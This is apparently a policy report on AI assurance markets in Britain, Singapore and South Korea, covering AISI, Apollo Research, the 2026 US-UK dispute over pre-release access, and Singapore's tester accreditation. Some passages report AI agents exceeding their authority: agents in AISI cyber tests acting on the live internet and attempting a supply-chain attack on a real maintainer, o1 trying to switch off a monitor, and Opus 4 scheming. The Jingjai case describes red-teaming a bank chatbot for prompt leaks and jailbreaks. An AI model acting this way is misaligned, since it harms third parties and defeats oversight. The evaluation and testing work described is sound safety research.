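In its first year the consortium is supposed to produce a voluntary code of ethics with a registration process, a skills framework, and a statement of what information assessors need from their clients. It will also recommend ways to make British qualifications compatible with foreign ones, including those in the EU and the United States, which could partly address the plan's weakness on exports. According to techUK's *One year on* (2026), published for a September meeting, the code, the framework and the work on information were all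 still in progress. The consortium is not late, since it has until about June 2027 to finish them, but buyers have nothing they can use yet.

The AI Assurance Innovation Fund is harder to trace. The government announced it as an £11 million fund for new ways to assess highly capable AI, with a first round of applications in spring 2026. In January 2026 the government awarded a contract worth £10.5 million before tax to NPL, Britain's national measurement institute, without a competition. According to the contract notice, DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), the contract runs for four years from April 2026 and pays for a new centre to develop tests, help companies validate their products and share what it learns. *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement* (Horton, 2026) calls the centre a central pillar of the fund.

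The published accounts do not make clear whether the £10.5 million came out of the £11 million. If it did, only about £500,000 remains for everyone else, roughly what DSIT spent on the Fairness Innovation Challenge, an earlier competition that supported four teams working on bias. In September, techUK was still asking what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications", so a small assurance company that expected a grant in the spring was still waiting in the autumn.

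Putting most of the money into a laboratory may still be a good decision. A hospital reading a test report needs to know how uncertain the result is and whether it would hold for its own patients. Crick (2026) makes this point more generally in *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*. NPL has long experience of measurement and uncertainty in other fields, and a small firm could not afford to develop measurement methods for everyone else. But the contract averages only about £2.6 million a year, so the centre will have to choose its problems carefully.

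NPL's Centre for AI Measurement had not finished choosing which testing problems to tackle first when it opened. NPL asked for evidence on the question in September and stopped taking replies on 9 October, a month before the official launch on 10 November. The programme in NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch* included talks on measurement protocols and an explanation of future funding and how organisations could work with the centre. It is too early to expect finished tools, but the centre should have results to show well before its contract ends in March 2030.

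Britain's government has changed since the roadmap came out, but the new one has kept the plan going. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade is now responsible for AI adoption. Kanishka Narayan, who announced the consortium in June, was still the minister for AI in November. He was due to address the NPL launch by video, and an official from the new department was to give a keynote. This is good evidence of continuity in staff and policy, but it doesn't show that there is more funding or any new law requiring British companies to buy assurance.

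### Who in Britain would pay

Demand is the weakest part of the plan. When DSIT surveyed 1,347 business leaders in seven industries, only 44% felt comfortable demonstrating that their AI systems complied with existing British rules. Many of those surveyed did not know what assurance was or why they might want it, so this lack of confidence may not create much work for assessors. Almost all had heard of risk assessments and performance testing, which a company can do for itself. Only 62% had heard of bias audits and 35% of red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults.

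Financial companies are among the specialists' main customers, together with life sciences and pharmaceutical firms. They are used to having their risks checked, which makes them easier to sell to. But DSIT's interviewees in finance tended to talk about risk management rather than assurance, and some saw value in adding AI to their existing processes. A large bank can have its own risk department test a model it has bought, and hire outsiders only for skills it lacks. Its growing use of AI would then create assurance work but little third-party business.

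The same thing has happened in national security. Karner and colleagues interviewed 15 people from government and industry in 2025 and found that the intelligence agencies had built their own assurance teams early, when there was little to buy, and still do most of the work themselves. The armed forces have fewer specialists, and several interviewees called outside help "critical" for them. Yet one also said colleagues saw assurance as "standing still and thinking about the problem" while others got on with delivery.

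Police forces show how a British market might work. When the police introduced live facial recognition, they asked NPL to test its accuracy and bias, and NPL subcontracted a private company. The police had a specific and controversial product, needed an outside opinion, and could give the testers access. Even this market is narrow, because police forces tend to return to a handful of companies that already have security clearance, so a new specialist firm would find it difficult to enter.

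The industry is more optimistic. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) reports that investors want assurance evidence before they invest, that insurers consider it when they decide on cover, and that purchasing teams have begun to write AI governance into contracts. These sources of demand are plausible, and they would reach companies that no regulator oversees. But techUK gives no figures, and its members include firms that sell assurance.

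Ordinary consumers are unlikely to press for assurance, because many assume that AI tools have already been checked and so have no reason to ask. Groves and her co-authors cite a British survey in which 53% of people wrongly believed that AI tools already need a certificate before they go on sale. Members of the public did tell DSIT's researchers that they would not trust checks by a profit-making developer alone, and that they looked for simple signs such as a familiar brand or a quality mark.

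British regulation gives companies some encouragement to buy AI assurance but rarely requires it. Guidance described in *AI Assurance*, published by a forum of British regulators called the DRCF, recommends that online services consider outside assessments when they judge their risks, but they are free not to hire anyone. DSIT found that some British customers looked to the EU's AI Act and New York's law on hiring tools when they sought assurance, so foreign laws may be supporting the British market as much as British laws are.

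A briefing published by the Social Market Foundation, a London think tank, recommended a three-year path to mandatory assurance standards, coordinated with the EU and the United States. It also recommended £50 million for prizes and other payments to companies that reach set technical goals. Mandatory standards would bring assurance firms customers much sooner than a code of ethics could, but they would also raise costs for the businesses that the government wants to adopt AI quickly. This may be why the roadmap relies on persuasion.

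## How British evaluators gain access to frontier models

Two London organisations test the most capable AI models before the public can use them. The AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the British government, and Apollo Research is a private start-up. Both need the cooperation of American developers, and in September 2026 AISI found that it needed the American government's cooperation too.

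### AISI's resources and record

The AI Security Institute (AISI) says it has a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), will receive about $10 million in 2026, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). That is roughly a ninth of AISI's budget. AISI still can't match what AI companies pay. Salaries below its senior leaders go no higher than £145,000, and many of its staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages to work there.

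The AI Security Institute (AISI) has no paying clients. It advises British departments and security agencies, and it gives developers its findings so that they can fix faults in their models. DSIT (2026) said in its annual report that AISI had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. AISI says that in late 2024 it and its American counterpart jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and that it later worked on a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5.

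According to CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 before its release in 2025 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all. In April 2026 AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

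In July 2026 AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, a few days after its release. They told it to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps. The network had no active defenders, so the result is only weak evidence of how the model would perform against a well-guarded company.

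An ordinary customer could not have compared Kimi K3 with the closed American models in this way. The evaluators tested the American models with some safeguards off, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. They didn't need to do this for Kimi K3, because its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

AISI can also report problems that a developer's own account does not include. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it said the model was better than its predecessor at staying within its authority. Later that month, AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. (A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people rely on.) The tests were different, so both findings could be true, but a buyer who read only OpenAI's document would not have learned about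 AISI's finding.

AISI has much less access to the companies than to their models. It says it has privileged access to their "development approaches", but The New York Times reports that its researchers receive no information about how companies train their top models. Perhaps developers discuss their safety plans with AISI but keep their training methods secret. Most of AISI's work is therefore evaluation and not auditing, as Brundage and colleagues define those terms.

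AISI has had a serious accident of its own. Between 25 and 28 July, AI agents in its cyber tests took unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some aimed at real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 cases in 122 attempts, according to extracts from its technical paper quoted by the software developer Willison. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 opened an account on the code-sharing site GitHub and contacted the maintainer of a public project in an attempted supply-chain attack. The attempts failed, and AISI knew of no harm.

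AISI disclosed the accident about a week later, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), and has since changed its security. The quick disclosure is evidence of its honesty. But the accident gives developers a reason to hesitate before handing over a dangerous model, and a small private evaluator might not survive a similar accident.

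### Apollo Research

Apollo, which CEPA describes as a start-up with headquarters in London, specialises in testing models for deception and scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims that its developers or users would not approve. It has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before their release.

In 2024 Apollo gave OpenAI's o1 a goal, let it discover that its developers wanted something else, and watched what it did. According to OpenAI's published account, o1 tried to switch off a monitoring system in 5% of runs of one test. In 2025 Apollo advised against releasing an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 because it schemed and deceived too often. Anthropic published the advice and said it had largely corrected the problem in later versions.

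Those models are now old, but the Opus 4 case is still good evidence that a private evaluator can give a powerful developer unwelcome advice and see it published. Apollo had no power to make Anthropic publish anything or invite it back.

### What happened in September 2026

AISI gets access through voluntary agreements. In early August the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Reuters that AISI could test almost every frontier model from a Western company before release, and that only the United States had similar access (Sandle). According to CEPA, OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have agreements with AISI.

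Anthropic broke the pattern within a month, when it released two versions of the same model on 1 September. Fable 5.1, which has strong safeguards, went on general sale, while Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, went only to approved American organisations. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time the company had bypassed AISI. AISI could presumably use Fable 5.1 like any other customer, but the safeguards would block much of what it most wanted to test.

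The American non-profit METR did test the model, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) cites its findings. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, describes fears of a "protectionist" trend among American developers.

OpenAI behaved differently at first. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and AISI tested the model that week, even though OpenAI gives it the company's highest cybersecurity risk rating. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites reports that AISI would not get access to any of the three, though neither company confirmed this.

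The likely reason was the White House's request that AISI wait for American reviews, which Politico reported on 24 September. The Office of the National Cyber Director sent the request to both companies. A British official confirmed the report the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The Americans said they wanted to make sure their own systems were secure before partners received the models.

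On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the decision. According to the Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), developers could again give AISI early access without coming into conflict with the administration. The reversal allowed them to share models but did not require them to.

| Model (2026) | Developer | Did AISI get access? |
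|---|---|---|
| Mythos, April | Anthropic | Yes |
| Mythos 5.1, 1 September | Anthropic | Not before release |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | OpenAI | Yes, in the week of release |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 22 September | Anthropic | Reportedly not before release |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna, 22 September | OpenAI | Reportedly not before release |

Cavanaugh and Camilleri's figure of 17 days without access runs from the first news of the request to the first news of its reversal. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 since 1 September, so AISI waited at least 40 days for that model. Google and Microsoft do not appear in these accounts of the dispute.

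### Whether American testing displaces allied testing

The US government had been seeking its own access to new models for months. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the government announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its older ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. A June order invited developers to give the government up to 30 days of access before release. By July, the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026).

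None of this has to exclude Britain, as the joint tests show, but how long AISI has to test a model depends largely on whether it must wait for CAISI. Suppose a developer plans to release a model on 1 March and gives it to CAISI on 30 January. If AISI can start the same day, each institute has 30 days. If AISI must wait until CAISI finishes, and CAISI uses the whole period, AISI has no time to test the model before release unless the developer postpones the launch.

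An American rule that only requires Britain to test second could end most British testing before release, because the delay could be long. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published by the AI Security Institute in 2024, reports that the quickest automated tests take one to two weeks, including checks and reporting. The deepest tests, which involve outside experts and sometimes studies of human users, can take several more weeks. A developer racing its rivals is unlikely to wait that long for a foreign agency it has no duty to satisfy.

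A senior American official told Politico that reviewing models first had been US policy "with every new frontier model". That is hard to reconcile with AISI's access to Mythos in April and GPT-6 Astra in September, unless the Americans had already finished reviewing both. More likely, the policy was informal and the White House began to insist on it only in September.

Britain was in a strong position to get the decision reversed. It has the better-funded institute and belongs to Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing group that includes the United States. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up AISI, told CEPA that its partnership with the US government was "very robust". The quick reversal partly supports his claim. Singapore and South Korea would find it harder to get their access back, because they are outside Five Eyes and have no comparable record of testing American models.

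Private evaluators may be less exposed to this kind of dispute. The reported request concerned a foreign government agency, and developers were still using other outside testers that month. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes work by Gray Swan, SecureBio and Irregular. A request aimed at AISI might not affect a London firm, but the firm would still lose access under a ban on all foreign users like the one in June.

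### Whether AISI helps or crowds out private firms

Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that AISI can no longer rely on privileged access and so needs a wider role. They want it to help write the requirements for their proposed domestic assurance for critical infrastructure. UKAS could then certify firms that meet them, giving public buyers a list of suppliers. They also want AISI to work with ARIA, Britain's agency for high-risk research, on subjects such as tracing what AI agents do. This would require a political decision to widen AISI's remit, and they warn against spreading its technical staff too thinly.

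The plan is sensible because British firms would keep some of the benefit even if American developers stopped sharing models. But AISI's advice carries weight partly because its staff have tested models that almost nobody else could. If AISI lost that access permanently, its requirements would gradually become less well informed, and foreign institutes would have less reason to copy them.

AISI already helps private firms. It gives away Inspect, and in June 2026 it published parts of the research tools behind its evaluations. Its staff also learn skills that few employers can teach, and some will leave to start companies, though these may not be British assurance companies. Bradley, for example, is founding an AI start-up in San Francisco.

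AISI also competes with the private sector. It hires from the same small group of specialists, and developers don't pay for its tests. Its work overlaps considerably with Apollo's. It has published research on models that hide their abilities, on whether models would sabotage safety research, and on signs of misalignment in Claude Opus 4.5 before its release. Developers have less reason to pay a London start-up for this work if they can get it free from a government they want to please.

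The launch of GPT-6 Astra suggests that free government testing has not destroyed demand for private testing. OpenAI used three private testers for a model that AISI also examined. SecureBio tested it for biological risks, which AISI also covers, and received a version that would answer harmful requests. Developers seem to want several opinions, at least on their most dangerous models.

AISI keeps much of its research private, and in 2024 it thought the science was too immature for independent tests to certify a system as safe. A bank or insurer that wants a signed report on a particular product therefore needs another assessor. So AISI probably helps firms that test business applications, through its tools and former staff, but makes work harder for the few that test frontier models.

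The government could ease that problem by paying private firms to run some of AISI's tests, while keeping tests that depend on secret intelligence in-house. AISI's agreements do little for Apollo, which must secure access on its own. If developers consented, AISI could hire approved firms as contractors, giving them the record of handling secrets that newcomers lack. AISI should not then decide which firms qualify, because it would be judging its own competitors and suppliers. Leaving certification to UKAS, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose, would reduce that conflict of interest.

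### Giving access a legal basis

After the 2024 election, British ministers planned an AI bill that would have covered large language models and given the institute some independence from ministers by making it an arm's-length body, according to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*. No such bill has become law.

In August 2026 Narayan said that the government would consider regulation if the voluntary system no longer protected the public. The September dispute was a fair test of that promise. A parliamentary committee called for an AI bill that month, but Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter. The Labour MP Alex Sobel has proposed a private member's bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI in Britain and require the government to monitor possible precursors.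 Such bills rarely pass without government support, and this one mainly aims to stop a technology rather than test existing models.

The simplest law would require any company that offers a frontier model in Britain to give AISI access for a fixed number of days before release. AISI would no longer depend on developers' goodwill, and a developer could not stop giving it access after a harsh report. Parliament could also let AISI share the work with accredited private firms, which would help the industry more than reserving the power for AISI.

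Even so, such a law would not have solved the September problem. Anthropic did not offer Mythos 5.1 to British customers, so a rule about products sold in Britain would have covered only Fable 5.1, the version with stronger safeguards. For the models released on 22 September, the companies would have faced a British law and a White House request that conflicted with it. They might have released the models later in Britain, or not at all, and British businesses would have suffered because of a dispute between governments.

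A statutory right of access would work best against a developer that was merely reluctant. It might also help one that wanted to cooperate, since a developer can more easily refuse an informal request from the US government when British law requires the opposite. If the US formally banned the export, Britain would have little leverage beyond threatening to keep the product out of its market.

An agreement between governments could deal with that problem directly. In November 2026 Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue when it holds the G20 presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office said it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. For British evaluators, the most useful commitment would be an American promise to let allied institutes test models at the same time as CAISI. This would disrupt the Americans' work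 less than a delay to their own reviews, and Britain can offer a larger testing staff in return, though Washington may still see little reason to agree.

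## Singapore's accreditation of AI testing firms

Singapore began with the testing firms, which Britain had left for later. In October 2026 it accredited five companies to test applications built on AI models, such as a bank's chatbot or a lawyer's search tool. The accreditor, the AI Verify Foundation, is a non-profit whose parent is the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency that regulates and promotes Singapore's digital industries. Clients give the firms access to the applications they test, so the firms are less exposed than AISI to decisions made in Washington. They still have to convince foreign customers that the accreditation has value.

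### From a toolkit to a sandbox

IMDA's *SG launches world's first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency* (2022) introduced the agency's first product, AI Verify, which organisations could use to assess their own systems. According to the AI Verify Foundation, AI Verify covered 11 principles of AI governance. IMDA launched the foundation in 2023 to develop the tools with private companies.

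For the pilot of February 2025, IMDA and the foundation had by May paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 outside specialist testers from around the world. Some of the lessons were practical. The AI Verify Foundation's *Vulcan x High Tech Manufacturing Firm* (2025) reports that the team had not foreseen how a large volume of test queries would affect the client's defences against malicious traffic. The AI Verify Foundation's *Fourtitude.ai x AIDX* (2025) reports that the testers of a chatbot for Malaysia struggled to interpret the share of attacks that succeeded because they had no other system for comparison.

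The same month, IMDA published the first version of its Starter Kit, a voluntary guide to testing applications built on language models. It covers invented answers, undesirable content, data leaks, and prompts designed to get around a system's safeguards.

In July 2025 the pilot became a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. IMDA and the foundation introduce clients to testers and offer guidance. The sandbox has no software environment of its own, and the testers work on their own systems or the client's. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), the results stay confidential unless a participant asks to share them. Participants publish a description of the method. The client gets no certificate or regulatory approval.

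By May 2026 the sandbox had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors, as the foundation reported in *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact* (2026). That total probably includes the pilot, since the pilot's 17 clients and the latest group's 13 add up to 30. If so, the sandbox added 13 tests in its first ten months, which is enough to learn from but not yet much of a market.

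### Testing a Thai bank's assistant

One of those 13 tests involved KBTG, the technology arm of the Thai bank KASIKORNBANK. Its employees use an assistant called Jingjai to ask about insurance, nearby hospitals and mutual funds. Jingjai is supposed to give facts but not advice. Vulcan, which later became one of the five accredited firms, ran the test.

The AI Verify Foundation's *Jingjai* describes the method in unusual detail. Vulcan and KBTG agreed on 11 threats. Eight came from Vulcan's standard list, including leaks of the system's instructions, help with fraud, and investment advice. The other three were local: insults to the monarchy (a crime in Thailand), the border dispute with Cambodia, and prejudice based on where people live or how well off they are.

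Vulcan combined each of the 11 threats with 29 attack techniques and four ways of writing: Thai, English, a mixture of the two, and Thai in Roman letters. An AI tool generated the resulting 1,276 test cases, and Vulcan's staff reviewed them. The testers also repeated identical attacks in separate sessions, because a language model may refuse a request once and comply the next time.

Attacks in Thai succeeded slightly more often than attacks in English, though the sample was small. Attacks in Romanised Thai succeeded less often, but Vulcan found that the assistant had not properly understood them, so the lower rate was not evidence of better safety. Jingjai handled the monarchy and the border dispute well but showed bias against people from rural areas. In one Thai test it recommended particular shares, which could count as regulated financial advice. In another it began to describe its own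 internal workings.

A bank would want to know about these faults, and a tester working only in English might have missed several of them. The case is good evidence that firms in the region have a skill that larger foreign competitors may lack. But the published account gives no success rates, so an outsider cannot tell how serious the problems were. The remedies in the case study include stronger controls and tighter monitoring. This advice may be right, but Vulcan could profit from it because the firm also sells filters and monitoring for AI applications.

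The test also showed that an application tester can only partly explain the bias it finds. The case study suggests that the bias might come from gaps in the data used to train the underlying model. If another company trained that model, KBTG could add a filter but could not correct the training.

The work was cheap compared with a frontier audit. Vulcan used fewer than three people for about two weeks. If a specialist costs $25,000 a month, as assumed earlier, two people would cost about $25,000 for that period, compared with at least $300,000 for an AAL-1 audit. KBTG gave Vulcan no data and did not have to review the test cases, but two of its staff spent about four weeks on the project.

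### How a firm gets accredited

Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, announced the AI Tester Accreditation Programme (AI TAP) in May 2026. Md Nur reports in *Singapore moves to certify AI testers as companies struggle to judge them* that Teo said companies wanting proper testing were asking "who can I trust as a tester?" The foundation launched the scheme five months later.

The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* requires a firm to offer testing as a service, so a company that only sells testing software does not qualify. The firm states which services it provides, and the foundation checks its competence in each against guidelines such as the Starter Kit. The firm also needs a relevant track record, sound finances and enough capacity to do the work, and its description of its business must match what it can do. It must also commit to business activity in Singapore,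 a condition that has little to do with competence.

The variety of assurance work held Britain back, and Singapore gets around it by assessing each service separately. It can accredit a firm for finding data leaks in chatbots without deciding whether the firm could also find bias in a recruitment tool. IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, made the same point at the launch, as AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) reports. Buyers therefore need to check which services a listed firm is accredited for.

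The foundation charges nothing for accreditation because it wants to keep the barrier low for capable firms. Accreditation lasts 12 months, which lets the foundation raise or change the requirements as methods improve. It may need to do so soon to cover AI agents, which can act on a user's behalf. IMDA released a guide to testing agents on the same day it announced the first five firms. One of Ng's examples of what could go wrong was an agent that removed another customer from the waiting list while booking a gym class. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026) explains that the guide has testers examine the agent's actions along the way as well as the outcome. A firm that is good at provoking a chatbot into a bad answer may not be good at examining those actions.

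The foundation says accreditation does not guarantee that a tested system is safe. A test covers a defined set of risks at one point in time. It does not cover later updates, newly discovered dangers or problems that arise when the client connects the system to other companies' software. If KBTG replaced Jingjai's underlying model a week after the test, Vulcan's report would no longer describe the system in use.

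AI TAP also covers only the testing of applications. Nobody assesses whether an accredited firm could audit a frontier developer, and tests like the one on Jingjai are poor preparation for that work, since Vulcan did not need to study training records or question managers about a release. Singapore has an AI Safety Institute that evaluates models, but that work is separate from the firms' accreditation. The narrower scope is reasonable for most buyers. A hospital choosing a chatbot needs to know whether it gives the right dose, and an audit of the company behind the model would not establish that.

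A more awkward gap is that the criteria the foundation published before the launch do not mention independence. They cover competence and the health of the business, whereas UKAS would also have to consider impartiality. A firm could apparently meet the criteria while earning most of its income from one client, or while selling repairs for the faults it finds.

### The first five firms

Four of the five accredited firms, Resaro, Vulcan, AIDX Tech and Knovel Engineering, specialise in AI testing or security. The fifth is PwC Singapore. All four specialists worked on the latest group of sandbox cases, and together they carried out nine of the 13 tests. The foundation was therefore judging several firms whose work it had already helped to arrange and publicise, which gave it useful evidence about them but also a reason to hope they would pass.

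AIDX is the clearest example of a small local specialist. *Ensuring Safe and Quality AI through Risk-Based Testing*, the business plan it presented at the National University of Singapore in 2024, forecast a loss of about S$180,000 in the first year and revenue of S$9.69 million by the fifth. Its chief executive, Yifan Jia, had spent more than seven years in the testing and certification industry, and AIDX planned to supply established certification companies with the AI tools they lacked. Its sandbox clients include the job site Jobstreet, the engineering group ST Engineering and a chatbot for children. The plan also listed consulting and "model repair" among its services, so AIDX could face the same conflict as Vulcan.

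Knovel's three clients in the latest group were an accounting start-up, a university medical school and the property company City Developments. The medical school wanted Knovel to test a voicebot that trains students to take information from patients and respond with empathy. These clients are varied, but they provide little evidence of an export business.

Vulcan, an AIFT product that offers both attacks on AI applications and protection against them, has more obvious foreign demand, thanks to KBTG. PwC Singapore, part of the international accounting and consulting network, has the least need of Singaporean accreditation to reach foreign clients, because they already know its name. If PwC finds the accreditation useful anyway, that would be a good sign for the scheme.

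Resaro has the strongest connections to the Singaporean state. Chia (2025) explains in *Investing in Trustworthy AI* that Temasek, the government-owned investment company, founded Resaro after concluding that there would be a market for AI assurance. Its clients include HTX, the science and technology agency for Singapore's police and other home-affairs services. According to Resaro (2026), the two have worked together since 2022 and signed a further agreement in April 2026. In the sandbox, Resaro tested a legal research tool for the Singapore Academy of Law.

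Resaro is also the most international of the specialists. It has a second headquarters in Germany, belongs to a German AI association and partners with TUM Venture Labs, which supports technology start-ups in Munich. It says its customers include defence and security agencies. Its German office could help it win European work, though some of the resulting jobs would be in Germany instead of Singapore.

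Three other firms, Advai, Ernst & Young and Asenion, had been named as possible applicants by May but were not in the first group. It is unclear whether they failed, applied too late or decided not to apply. The reason matters because a scheme that rejects weak firms deserves more confidence than one that accepts every applicant.

### A promoter that also accredits

IMDA helps create the market that its subsidiary, the foundation, is meant to oversee. IMDA writes the testing guidelines and finds clients for the sandbox. It also planned to pay part of some clients' testing fees, on conditions that included testing in Singapore. The foundation accredits firms and offers them introductions to customers. A long list of accredited firms makes the policy look successful, and removing one would be embarrassing.

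Resaro shows how these roles can overlap. IMDA (2025) lists the company in its directory, describing its products and giving buyers a contact. IMDA also admitted it to Spark, a programme that helps technology firms sell to the government. According to Resaro, its co-chief executive, April Chin, said admission gave buyers confidence because IMDA had already examined the company's finances and technology. The foundation later examined Resaro's finances and technology for AI TAP, and a refusal would have contradicted IMDA, its parent.

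Resaro is also a premier member of the foundation. TechNode Global reported that when the foundation began, its seven premier members were to guide its strategy. They included IMDA, Google, Microsoft, IBM and Aicadium, another Temasek venture. None of this shows that Resaro influenced its own accreditation, but a foreign buyer would want to know who made the decision and whether the foundation excluded its members from it. The large technology companies also have an interest, and they have no obvious reason to object to a scheme that examines their customers' applications but not their models.

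Singapore has some good answers. Because accreditation is free, the foundation does not lose a fee when it turns a firm away. IMDA and the foundation have also learned a lot from the sandbox, and a small country might struggle to find a second group of people who understand the work as well. Singapore wants companies to see it as a trustworthy place to build and use AI, and a scandal at an accredited firm would damage that reputation far more than a short list of accredited firms would.

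The last argument is the strongest, but it depends on someone finding the bad work. Test results are confidential, and a client that receives a flattering report may not question it. The foundation could make discovery more likely by rechecking a sample of each firm's tests and publishing its reasons when it suspends or narrows an accreditation. It could also have foreign experts make the accreditation decisions for firms with close ties to the state.

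Handing the scheme to the national accreditor, the Singapore Accreditation Council, might help, though less than it first appears. The council has accredited certifiers of AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001 since February 2025, but Enterprise Singapore, whose job is to help Singaporean companies grow, leads that programme. AI TAP's first real test will probably come in October 2027, when the original five accreditations expire.

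### Recognition abroad and the proposed standard

Acceptance by foreign regulators or major buyers is the condition that matters most for exports, but none appears to have agreed to accept AI TAP accreditation yet. In its description of the scheme, the foundation promises its own recognition and names no foreign body that will rely on the accreditation. This is hardly surprising, because the five firms had held their accreditation for less than two months by early December 2026.

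IMDA and the American standards agency NIST have published documents that match parts of AI Verify to NIST's guidance on AI risk. These documents can save a company from doing similar paperwork twice, but they do not commit any American regulator or buyer to accept a test by AIDX or Resaro.

Foreign clients can still choose to trust a Singaporean tester, as KBTG did with Vulcan before AI TAP existed. That is encouraging for Vulcan but weak evidence of the accreditation's value. Accreditation should matter more to a bank that has never heard of Vulcan, but that bank may ask why its own regulator should care about a decision by IMDA's subsidiary.

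The commitment to business activity in Singapore could make foreign recognition harder to win. A foreign government might reasonably ask why it should recognise Singapore's testers when its own firms must do business in Singapore to join the list. It could impose the same condition in return, and a firm that wanted to work across Southeast Asia might then need an office in every country. The commitment is still sensible if the aim is to build a local industry, and a small local presence may make a firm easier to supervise.

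Singapore's main reply is that it wants to shape the rules while they are still unsettled. The foundation argues that the shortage of technical testers gives the country a chance to help define good testing, according to EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026). In April 2026 Singapore proposed an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, on testing generative AI through red teaming and benchmarking, which compares systems' scores on a common set of tasks.

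The standard would address the problem that AIDX met in the pilot. Vulcan now chooses attacks from its own private library, partly for their success in producing faults, and another firm might choose quite different ones. If both firms tested the same chatbot, one might report twice as many successful attacks only because it chose different attacks. IMDA and EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) says the proposal should make results easier to reproduce and compare. The proposal draws on AI Verify, the Starter Kit and the sandbox, so Singapore's firms would already know much of the method if other countries adopted it in roughly that form.

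Singapore presented its proposed standard for AI testing at a meeting of more than 35 national standards bodies, including those of the United States, China and Britain, and each can seek changes. Even if the standard succeeds, it would describe how to test, and buyers would still need to know whether a particular firm had followed it. Singapore would have a head start, but anyone could use the standard once it was published. UKAS, which has lacked suitable standards for judging AI testers, could use it to accredit British competitors.

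AI TAP's best early opportunity for recognition abroad may be in Southeast Asia. Singapore leads the AI work of a digital trade standards group run by ASEAN, the regional association, and in April it helped train other members in AI standards. Its testers also have experience with the region's languages and local prejudices. If a Thai banking regulator accepted reports from accredited firms, even for one kind of test, AI TAP would gain its first real recognition abroad. The regulator would probably want some say in how Singapore chose those firms.

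Teo also offers a broader defence of AI TAP that does not depend on exports. She argues that a company deciding where to put an AI research centre should consider whether the surrounding system is trusted and well governed. On that view, AI TAP succeeds if a Singaporean hospital buys a better chatbot or a foreign company opens a laboratory in Singapore, even if no other country recognises the accreditation. This is a realistic aim for a small country, but the benefit would go mostly to companies using AI, and the testing industry could stay quite small.

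## Verification and certification under South Korea's AI law

South Korea, unlike Britain and Singapore, has a general AI law. The AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and applies to foreign companies whose AI affects Korean users or markets, even if they have no office in the country. It also directs public bodies to favour some products that have passed an assessment. However, none of its binding articles requires a company to hire an assessor, so the act does not guarantee Korean assessors customers.

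### What the law requires and what it only encourages

In the official English translation from the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026), the title of article 30 uses the word "support" for verification and certification, while the titles of articles 31 and 32 use the word "obligation". Under article 30, the science minister may help organisations that verify and certify AI voluntarily, as the legal guide Chambers explains. The help can include money for small companies, according to *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), an analysis of the Act by the Washington think tank ITIF.

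The most widely applicable duty is transparency. Companies must tell users when a product relies on generative or high-impact AI, and must label AI-generated content. High-impact AI can seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. The *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, lists high-impact areas including energy, drinking water, health care, transport, hiring, lending and the assessment of schoolchildren.

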